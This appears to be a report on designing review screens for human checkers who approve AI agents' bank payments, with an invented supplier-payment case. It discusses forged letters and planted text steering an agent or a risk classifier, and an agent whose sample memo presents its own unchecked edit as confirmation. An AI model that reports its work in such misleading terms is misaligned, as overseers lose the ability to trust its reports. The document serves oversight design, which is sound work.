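France has added a data source that could expose a mule account even when the payee's name matches. Since May 2026, payment firms have had to report accounts linked to fraud to a national file run by the Banque de France. Each report contains the account number and details such as the fraudster's method. The bank that holds the account investigates and adds its opinion, and the reporting firm can correct a mistaken report. Other firms use the reports in their own fraud checks. The file can't identify an account that nobody has reported, and the Banque de France has not yet published results.

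### Dynamic linking as action binding

A name check happens before approval, so it can't prevent someone from changing the payment afterwards. EU payments law addresses this with dynamic linking, a form of action binding already in use. The rule, set out in *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, ties an authorisation code to the amount and payee the payer saw.

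In Barclaycard's example, a criminal intercepts a £100 payment and changes it to £1,000 for a different recipient. The code for the original payment doesn't match the altered instruction, so the bank must reject the instruction. The same method would block a payment that an agent altered after approval. The law protects only the payer's approval, so a bank that wants the same protection for an employee's approval has to build it.

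The authentication code for a batch payment covers every payee, but according to the European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, the payer only has to be able to check the list of payees if they wish. Someone could therefore validly approve 300 supplier payments without reading any of the names.

The Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement recommends showing more than the two details the law requires. Its list includes whether the payment is single or recurring and a notice that approval is irrevocable. For a first transfer to an account, the screen should also show if nobody has checked the payee's name against the account number. The payer should have a clear option to refuse. An agent's packet could use the same list. The notice about a missing name check would be especially useful because a checker may otherwise assume that every payee's name has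 been checked.

### How people respond to payment warnings

In Kirchmann's expert opinion, customers who often see "No match" or "Verification not possible" may become frustrated and ignore later warnings. Swan, a payments company, reported that during the first week of the EU service, matches and close matches together made up more than 70% of results in most markets and more than 80% in the more mature ones. So in some markets, perhaps a fifth to almost a third of checks ended in "no match" or no answer. Fraud is far rarer, so nearly all of those payments must have been harmless.

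Some of the problems came from the banks' software. In May 2026 the Finnish financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, published *Banks’ instant payment services largely well implemented*, a review of nine banks. Several had outages or difficulty matching names reliably, and some gave warnings that didn't fully meet the legal requirements. FIN-FSA told banks to warn clearly that the money may go to the wrong recipient and to explain how going ahead affects the bank's liability. If the bank has done the check properly and the customer ignores a mismatch, the customer may have no right to a refund.

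A clear warning may still fail if a fraudster has prepared the victim for it. The Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement writes that manipulation makes people less able to take in their bank's messages, and that banks must protect such customers in spite of themselves. It suggests that banks consider detecting whether a customer is on a call while approving an unusual payment. They could then delay or block the payment instead of adding another message.

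A bank's checker is unlikely to have a fraudster on the phone explaining away a warning, but the AI agent's rationale can have a similar effect. If the agent writes that the payee's name differs because the landlord has hired a property manager, the checker has an explanation for the mismatch before seeing the warning. The bank could reduce this risk by showing the warning first and keeping the agent's explanation separate.

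None of this evidence compares people who saw a payment warning with similar people who didn't. The closest experimental result is the approval fatigue among users of coding agents, who refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. It supports Kirchmann's concern, although those users were answering routine permission requests rather than warnings about money.

EU lawmakers have already removed one warning that was usually wrong. Banks used to screen each transfer for people under EU asset freezes, but the large majority of the transfers they flagged involved nobody on the list. Banks rejected flagged instant transfers because there was no time to investigate them. The EU now requires banks to screen their own customers for these asset freezes at least once a day, and forbids them to repeat this check during an instant transfer. Banks can similarly verify a new payee's account number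 carefully when it enters their records, and could then avoid flagging every later payment to it.

### Why most alerts are false

Consider 10,000 proposals, of which 20 are bad. A flag catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly fires on 5% of the rest. It raises

- 0.90 × 20 = 18 real alerts
- 0.05 × 9,980 = 499 false alerts

Only 18 of the 517 alerts (3.5%) are real. The flag is still informative, because a flagged proposal is about 17 times as likely to be bad as an average one, and only 2 of the 9,483 unflagged proposals are bad. But a checker will see about 28 false alerts for every real one. Investigating all the alerts at five minutes each takes 43 hours, or nearly two and a half hours for each bad proposal found.

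Making the flag more sensitive barely improves this. Firing less often on sound proposals helps much more:

| Flag | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| Catches every bad proposal | 20 | 499 | 3.9% |
| Fires on 1% of sound proposals instead of 5% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| Alerts only when two such flags both fire | 16 | 25 | 39% |

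The last row assumes two flags, each as accurate as the original, whose errors are independent. Requiring both flags for an alert loses about two of the original 18 real alerts. The bank would still stop more bad payments if checkers acted on all 16 remaining alerts but would have dismissed at least three of the original 18.

Risk flags that err independently are hard to find. "New account number" and "first payment to this account" both appear whenever a genuine landlord changes banks, so requiring both would remove few false alerts. The Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement recommends looking for chains of risky steps. In one example, a customer closes a savings account, adds a payee and raises a payment limit, then requests an unusually large transfer. Each step is common, but the sequence has fewer harmless explanations.

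Bad proposals may also be much rarer than 20 in 10,000. The ECB's *Gemeinsamer Bericht von EBA und EZB über Betrug im Zahlungsverkehr* (2025), a press release on its joint report with the European Banking Authority, puts fraud at about 0.002% of the value of payments in the European Economic Area in 2024. The share of payments by number may differ, and the figure leaves out an agent's honest mistakes. But if the same share of proposals were bad, or one in 50,000, the original flag would raise about 2,800 false alerts for each correct one.

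The fraud rate also varies by payment type. In France, fraud accounted for 0.041% of the value of instant transfers in 2025, about 27 times the share for all transfers. A flag with the same error rates would therefore be right far more often on instant transfers, and a bank could apply the rules that raise more false alarms only to those.

### What a useful flag contains

Since most alerts will be false, checkers need to be able to settle them quickly. A label such as "high risk" gives them nothing to investigate. Citibank's final warning on the Revlon payment had a similar fault, because it gave no amount. A useful flag names the rule that fired, the value that triggered it and the record that could settle the matter. For the dental practice's rent, it might read:

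- Rule: first payment to this account for an existing payee.
- Value: the new account ends in 4471. The last eight rent payments went to an account ending in 0926.
- Record to check: the landlord's contact details as they stood before today's message.

The bank's software should take the account numbers from its payment history, not from the agent. These details let a checker see at once that the landlord's account has changed and what to do about it, and make some false alerts easy to dismiss. For example, if a rule flags $18,400 as three times the usual rent, the checker can see from the lease that the practice has switched from monthly to quarterly payments.

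Nobody in these sources has tested this format on bank staff. The main evidence for it comes from the maze experiments, in which people relied less on wrong answers when the display made checking much easier.

### Testing whether a second view is independent

To find out whether the evidence in a packet agrees only because it all comes from one forged letter, a bank can ask who supplied each piece, whether the agent can change it and whether it rests on a document the checker has already seen:

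| What the checker consults | Who supplied the information | Can the agent change it? | Does it rest on the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee record after the agent's update | The letter's author, through the agent | Yes | Yes |
| Another AI model's summary of the letter | The letter's author | No | Yes |
| Name check using the name in the letter | The receiving bank, about a name the letter's author chose | No | Partly |
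| Name check using the name in the lease | The receiving bank, about a name the landlord gave earlier | Only if it can edit the lease record | No |
| Call to the number in the letter | The letter's author | No | Yes |
| Call to a number already on file | The landlord | Only if it can edit contact details | No |

The agent's lack of write access isn't enough to protect against a forged letter. Even if the second model is a separate system from another company and the agent can't influence it, its output will still contain the forger's account number if that number is in the letter.

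A call-back to a number already on file can pass all three tests. The Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement recommends calling the payee when there is doubt, particularly after a recent change of bank details. Replying by email is a poor substitute, even if the reply goes to the landlord's usual address. The same report describes fraudsters who break into email accounts and announce new bank details to the owner's real contacts. An incoming call that shows the landlord's number isn't enough either, because callers can fake the number displayed.

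The phone number "on file" must be one that was on file before the request arrived. If the agent is allowed to update contact details, it could process the forged letter and store the forger's phone number with the new account. An employee who then called that number would be following the procedure but would reach the forger. The bank should block the agent from editing contact details, or show the checker the older number and the date someone last verified it.

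A busy landlord may just say yes to "Is your new account number the one ending in 4471?", so the employee can instead ask whether the landlord has changed banks and, if so, have them read out the full account number. The employee then types that number into a separate field and the bank's software compares it with the payment instruction, which keeps the agent from supplying or summarising the landlord's answer.

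Calling about all 517 alerts would take too long, so a bank might reserve calls for changed account details and large payments it can't reverse. A call also can't expose a dishonest employee at the landlord's office if that employee answers the phone. But if the landlord says it never changed banks, the checker has a reason to refuse both the wire and the change to the payee record, even if the rest of the packet is consistent.

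## Building a packet: published guidance and a worked supplier payment

A checker can expose a forged letter by calling a known number, but will call only if something in the packet gives them a reason to. Published guidance consistently recommends showing reviewers the proposed action and its likely consequences, but differs on whether to show them the agent's reasoning too.

### Whether to show the agent's reasoning

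Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes advice for companies that build agents with its tools. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends giving reviewers the proposed action, the agent's reasoning chain, the data sources and the potential consequences. AWS argues that a reviewer who sees only the action has too little context, so the review becomes a formality. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* has a similar list, but with the agent's history of actions instead of the data sources.

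Hossain and colleagues build their consequence screen from the monitor's record instead of the agent's account because, under their assumptions, planted text can't alter the record.

AWS accepts much the same argument in its advice on deciding which requests need approval. It says fixed rules should determine the final decision, rather than a language model that has read the same untrusted content as the request, because an attacker's text could cause the model to mark the request as low-risk. But that text could also shape the reasoning chain that AWS wants reviewers to read.

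The best argument for showing an agent's reasoning is that it can reveal a mistaken belief. If the agent writes that a supplier has agreed a higher price, a checker who knows of no such agreement can object. A record of tool calls would show which files the agent opened, but not what it concluded from them.

Neither side has tested whether showing the agent's reasoning helps the checker. AWS presents its list as good practice and reports no experiment. None of the four screens that Hossain and colleagues compared included the agent's reasoning, so their results can't show whether leaving it out helped. In other research, people given explanations often followed an AI more without judging its answers more accurately, although notes on every answer option helped students catch errors. A reasonable compromise is to keep the reasoning, put it after the evidence and label it as the agent's claim.

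### What supervisors expect of human review

Financial supervisors now openly doubt that adding a person makes a process safe. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international standard setter, considered it more important to retain overall accountability. In draft guidance published on 10 June, the FSB listed common misconceptions about AI, including the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight. It also warned that overreliance and automation bias can weaken oversight.

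One of the FSB's case studies shows why a reviewer needs more than the AI's summary. A regional bank built an "AI Approver Assistant" that extracts figures from small businesses' documents and writes credit narratives. It cut the time to prepare a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes, and in tests it matched manual review at spotting inconsistencies. Credit approvers rated more than 70% of its text as valuable reference material. But its accuracy in extracting financial data was "over 80%", so almost one figure in five could be wrong, and an approver who saw only the narrative couldn't tell which.

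The FSB's draft says that explaining an agent's result may mean tracing its intermediate decisions and tool calls as well as its final output, and it suggests activity logs for this purpose. Such a log is better suited to an investigator who has time to study it than to a checker working through a queue, since participants in Microsoft's study accepted nearly half of the wrong answers even with a full log.

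Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority, said that people should check results at many points in a long chain of AI processes, not just at the end, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026). For a supplier payment, that would mean checking a new account number on the day it enters the bank's records, before any payment uses it.

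The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reported that the guidance now recommends clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents "do not reason like humans". This matters for the packet because a checker may take a colleague's tidy memo as a sign of careful work, but a language model can write an equally tidy memo about work it has done badly. The guidance is voluntary, and DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes it as a flexible framework, so each bank still has to design its own screen.

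EU law will be binding, but on fewer decisions. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment has delayed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that assessing the creditworthiness of individuals counts as high-risk, but the Act's list does not include paying a supplier.

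Article 14 doesn't prescribe a screen either, and a bank could try to satisfy the point about automation bias with a training course or a notice.

### A supplier payment with the rationale first

In this invented example, a supplier, Tarn Valley Joinery, has refitted a branch of a UK bank. The purchase order, which the bank issued before the work began, is for £42,800. The bank's purchasing agent proposes to pay £48,200 because it swapped two digits when it read the invoice. Yesterday the agent also processed a forged letter, sent by email, that gave new bank details for the supplier. Nobody checked the change.

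One problem is therefore the agent's own mistake, and the other is an outsider's fraud. A packet could hide both behind a paragraph like this:

> Tarn Valley Joinery has completed the Leeds branch refit, and the branch manager has signed off the work. The payment falls within the project's £60,000 budget and will settle the invoice before its due date. Tarn Valley has worked with the bank since 2023 without a dispute, and the payment uses the bank details in the supplier's current record. I recommend approval.

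Below the paragraph are the amount, £48,200, the supplier's name and two buttons. The purchase order and invoice are behind a link.

Each sentence about the supplier and the project is true, but a checker could verify the whole paragraph and still approve an overpayment to a thief. The payment is within the budget, but a payment of £59,000 would be too, so this doesn't show that the amount is correct. The bank details are in the current record because the agent entered them yesterday.

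A better agent might have pointed out both facts. The packet has to work when the agent doesn't, because that is when the bank needs a checker.

### The same payment with the evidence first

In the second packet, the bank's software fills in everything above the last row from records the agent can't edit. The agent's paragraph comes last.

| Part of the packet | What the checker sees |
|---|---|
| Exact payment | Send £48,200.00 to the account ending 5562. The bank can't recall this payment. |
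| Diff: amount | Purchase order: £42,800.00. This payment: £48,200.00, which is £5,400.00 more. |
| Diff: account | Last nine payments: account ending 3308. This payment: account ending 5562, added yesterday. |
| Original documents | Invoice, open at the total. Purchase order, from the purchasing system. Letter with new bank details, attached to an email received yesterday. |
| Flag: amount | The payment is 12.6% above the order. The limit is 2%. Check for an approved change to the order. |
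| Flag: account | The account changed one day before this payment. Call the number in the signed 2023 contract. |
| Ledger history | Nine payments since 2023, all to the account ending 3308. |
| Name check | Name in the contract: Tarn Valley Joinery Ltd. Result: close match. Account holder: Tarn Valley Joinery Services Ltd. |
| Call-back | Not made. Approval is locked until an employee records the result. |
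| Agent's claim, not verified | The supplier has completed the refit, and the payment falls within the budget. (The full paragraph opens from here.) |

The software takes the name for the name check from the contract, because the forger controls what the letter says.

### What the checker finds at each step

The top line shows what will happen if the checker approves, which is what the rest of the packet has to justify. Neither problem is obvious from that line, because £48,200 is a plausible price for refitting a branch and few people would remember a supplier's account number.

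The checker can see both problems in the diff within seconds. The £5,400 gap may also mean that two neighbouring digits in the amount were swapped, because such a swap always changes a number by a multiple of nine, and £5,400 is nine times £600. About one in nine whole-pound differences is a multiple of nine by chance, so the checker still needs to see the invoice.

The invoice total is £42,800, the same as on the order, so the supplier hasn't raised its price and the agent has misread the figure. If the total had been £48,200, the checker would have had to find out whether someone at the bank had agreed to extra work.

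The documents are much less help with the account. The letter has the right logo and a real director's name. The invoice shows the old account number, but it arrived two weeks before the letter, so it would show the old number even if the supplier had changed banks. Neither document shows who owns the new account.

The flags point the checker to the record that would settle each question, but add no new facts to the diff. The phone number comes from the contract instead of the letter.

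The ledger shows that the account is new for a supplier with a steady history. This is suspicious, but the same is true whenever an established supplier changes banks. The name check raises a more specific doubt because the account belongs to a company with a slightly different name, though it could be a sister company. If the agent's paragraph had come first and described Tarn Valley Joinery Services as the supplier's billing arm, many checkers would probably have accepted the close match.

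The call exposes the fraud, because the supplier's bookkeeper says the company hasn't changed banks. The checker refuses the payment, has the new account removed from the supplier's record, and reports the letter to the bank's fraud team. The team can then look for similar letters about other suppliers.

By the time the checker reaches the agent's claim, it adds little to the decision. It is still worth reading, because the sentence about the "current record" shows that the agent treated its own edit as confirmation. The bank will want to correct that behavior before the next letter arrives.

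A checker who finds the wrong amount may send the proposal back for correction and think the review has worked. Ten minutes later, the agent proposes a payment of £42,800, which matches the order and the invoice but would still go to the thief. The software should therefore carry every unresolved flag over to the new proposal and show the earlier refusal with its reason.

### How missing evidence appears

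The packet is incomplete at first because nobody has made the call. The screen shows this where the result will go, as Hossain and colleagues recommend, and the approval button stays locked.

Gaps differ in what they mean, so the screen needs more than one label for them. Suppose the checker looks for an approved change to the purchase order:

- "None found. Purchasing system searched at 10:40" means that the search worked, and is fairly good evidence that nobody approved a higher price.
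- "Search failed. Purchasing system unavailable since 10:15" is no evidence either way.
- "Not searched" means that the checker can still ask for a search.

An empty box could mean any of these. A green tick would be worse if it meant only that the agent had reported doing the work, as it did in Microsoft's study.

If nobody at the supplier answers the phone, the gap remains, and the bank needs a rule for what happens next. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the system notifies another reviewer or falls back on a safe default, usually blocking the action. For this payment, blocking means the supplier waits a day or two. The system should record the result as expired, not refused, so that nobody later reads it as a judgement about the supplier.

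### If the payment changes after approval

Suppose the agent now prepares a correct proposal for £42,800 to the old account. The checker approves it at 11:20, and the bank's next payment run is at 16:00. Another forged letter, a software fault or an attempted correction by the agent could change any detail of the payment before then.

Bernstein's *Approval cards v2*, the documentation for software that sends agents' actions to a person for approval, describes one way to tie the approval to what the person saw. The software puts everything on the approval card into a single record and calculates its hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the record changes. The person's decision must include this code, and the software rejects the decision if the code matches no card it issued. It also rejects a decision that arrives after the card's deadline, even if the approval button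 is still visible in a chat window.

This protects the step from the screen to the decision, but the bank also has to protect the step from the decision to the payment. At 16:00, its payment software should recalculate the code from the instruction it is about to run and compare the result with the approved code. If the amount has changed to £42,900, the codes differ and the checker gets a new packet that shows the £100 change. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built took a median of 24 milliseconds per check, so repeating a check need not cause a noticeable delay.

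The choice of fields matters more than how the code is calculated. Suppose the approved instruction reads "pay supplier 2041 £42,800". If someone changes the account number in the supplier's record at 14:00 and the payment software looks it up at 16:00, the instruction is unchanged, so its code still matches, but the money goes to the new account. The bank must look up the account number before it shows the packet, and then bind the approval to that number. Approving only the settings left a similar gap in the Revlon payment.

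Some changes should void an approval even though the payment is the same. If the supplier phones at 15:00 to say it has gone into administration, the approval is based on facts that no longer hold. A bank can't list every such event in advance, but it can void the approval when a new flag appears and keep the time between approval and payment short.

### Recording what the checker saw

To learn from its mistakes without waiting for a court case like Citibank's, a bank needs a routine record of what its checkers saw. AWS advises logging who reviewed an action, when the system notified them, when they responded, what they decided and why, and whether the request went to anyone else. It also advises storing the packet's contents before notifying the reviewer, so that the bank has a copy even if the agent's run later fails.

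Bernstein adds protection against later editing. Its software writes each card to a log in which every entry includes a code calculated from the one before, so altering or deleting an old entry breaks the sequence from that point on. The codes also depend on a secret key, so an outsider can't recalculate them to hide a change. An employee who holds the key might be able to, which is a reason to keep it away from the people and agents whose decisions the log records.

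Bernstein's card would still lack information a bank needs. It contains the agent's stated intent, an estimate of how much damage the action could do, the means of undoing it and the deadline, but has no place for source documents or independent data. It shows the action itself only as a tool name and a hash of the tool's settings, so a checker couldn't see that a payment was for £48,200. The bank's record should contain the amounts and account numbers in plain form, and a copy of each document as it was at the time. A link isn't enough, because the supplier's record may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

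For the joinery payment, the entry might look like this:

| Recorded item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Packet shown | Full copy, with its code, displayed at 10:42 |
| Documents opened | Invoice at 10:43, letter at 10:44 |
| Call-back | 10:51, to the number in the 2023 contract. Supplier's bookkeeper: no change of bank |
| Agent's claim opened | 10:55 |
| Decision | Refused at 10:56 |
| Checker's reason | Amount misread from invoice. New account not the supplier's |

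The record proves what was on the screen, but not that the checker read it or that it was true. It's most useful after a bad payment has gone out. If the saved packet shows the old and new accounts side by side, the bank should ask why the checker approved the payment despite the difference. If the packet never contained the old account, retraining the checker wouldn't help. The bank can also use saved packets as realistic cases for testing other employees.

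### What each choice rests on

Some parts of this design are based on experiments, though none of those experiments involved bank staff reviewing an agent's payments. Other parts are based on a single well-documented failure. Several rest only on judgement, including a few that sound obvious.

| Choice | Basis | Main support and its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State the payment's effect first | Incident, experiment | The Revlon approvers never saw the total. In the four-screen test, the gain over a plain log was uncertain. |
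| Put old and new values side by side | Incident | Citigroup's $81 trillion entry passed two people. Nobody has tested whether a comparison would have stopped it. |
| Open documents on the same screen | Experiment | Most people opened documents beside an answer, but few clicked links. The two results come from different studies. |
| Name the rule, value and record in each flag | Judgement | People relied less on wrong answers when checking was much easier, but in mazes. |
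| Show ledger history and a name check | Judgement | Name checks are in wide use, but no controlled test has measured their effect. |
| Require a call-back for a changed account | Judgement | Payment authorities recommend it. No experiment has compared outcomes. |
| Put the agent's claim last | Experiment, indirect | A summary had less influence when it came after product reviews than when it came before them. |
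| Label the claim as unverified | Judgement | A similar disclosure made no measurable difference in the fund experiment. |
| Show gaps as gaps | Judgement | Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers notice them. |
| Void the approval if anything changes | Law, incident | EU law already requires this for payers. The Revlon case shows the danger of binding only settings. |
| Keep a copy of the packet | Judgement | It helps an investigation afterwards and can't stop the payment. |

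The "Not verified" label is probably the weakest entry, because it will be on every packet and people stop noticing words that never change. The position of the claim should affect checkers more than the label does. A bank could easily test this by moving the claim to the top of the packet in half of its planted cases.

### Whether a fuller packet slows review

This checker spent 14 minutes on one payment, but no checker can do that for every payment. If a bank required it, its checkers would soon start deciding without reading the packet. AWS warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the FSB's June recommendations as shaped by the limits of human review at scale.

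The full packet is only for proposals that need it. Take the imagined team with 400 proposals a day, and suppose that 20 of them involve a changed account or a mismatch and take ten minutes each, including a call. The other 380 get a short packet and take 16.3 seconds each, the median for the simplest screen in the four-screen experiment:

- full packets: 20 × 10 minutes = 200 minutes
- short packets: 380 × 16.3 seconds = 103 minutes

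That comes to about five hours, compared with 1.8 hours for reading a short description of each action and 67 hours for spending ten minutes on each. The objection is partly right, because the extra checking adds more than three hours a day. If the bank's rules let 300 of the simplest payments go through without approval, the total falls to 3.7 hours.

AWS's two guidance pages differ on which actions need a person's approval. The security guidance allows only actions that read data to proceed without approval, and requires one reviewer for even a low-risk change. The reliability guidance allows low-risk actions to proceed without approval if the bank can reverse them, and medium-risk ones to proceed while an operator is notified. A person approves only high-risk or irreversible actions. The stricter version would send a checker far more trivial requests, and the checker might then look less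 carefully at the serious ones. The looser version is harder to apply to payments, because even a small payment is hard to reverse.

People can also approve a rule once instead of every action under it. In another of the FSB's case studies, an agent at a large bank proposes new rules for detecting card fraud, and the bank's fraud analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. AWS also allows standing approvals for routine actions, provided each one covers a specific action and the bank can revoke it. "Pay Tarn Valley Joinery up to £50,000" would be a dangerous standing approval, since it would have allowed payment to the forged account. The approval should name the account number and lapse if that number changes.

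The protection then depends on which proposals get the full packet. The FSB's draft gave transactions above certain thresholds as an example of actions that need human approval, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). A threshold of £50,000 would have missed the joinery payment. A lower one would help, but a thief can ask for less, and an agent can split one payment into several. A changed account is a better trigger for this kind of fraud, whatever the amount, and the bank can combine it with a monthly limit on the total paid to each supplier. The bank should use fixed rules to apply these triggers to its own records, because an agent that decides which of its proposals are routine also decides how closely people check them.

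### A shorter packet for a routine payment

Now suppose the same agent proposes the monthly payment to the company that cleans the branch. The whole packet could fit in a few lines:

> The agent proposes to send £1,260.00 to Moorside Cleaning, account ending 7714. The bank can't recall this payment. The account and amount match those of the last 11 monthly payments, and the invoice and purchase order agree. A call-back on 14 January confirmed the account. There are no flags and no missing evidence. You can open the invoice, the purchase order and the agent's claim.

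The shorter packet follows the same sequence as the longer one. The exact payment comes first, and the comparison takes one line because nothing has changed. The agent's paragraph stays collapsed because a checker who can see that the payment matches the order and the last 11 months of payments doesn't need an argument for it.

A payment should qualify for this version only if every check has returned a result and an employee has at some point confirmed the account by phone. The age of the account is a poor substitute for that call. If the bank trusted any account on file for 90 days, a forger could get a new account number into the record and wait 90 days. If there is any mismatch, however small, the checker should see the full packet, with the difference at the top.

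The short packet will nearly always be right, which is a weakness because a checker who sees 380 clean packets a day may start approving them without reading the account number. Anthropic's testers similarly refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. The bank may do better to let payments this regular go through on fixed rules and have someone examine a random sample the next morning. For a £1,260 cleaning bill, finding a mistake a day late is probably acceptable.
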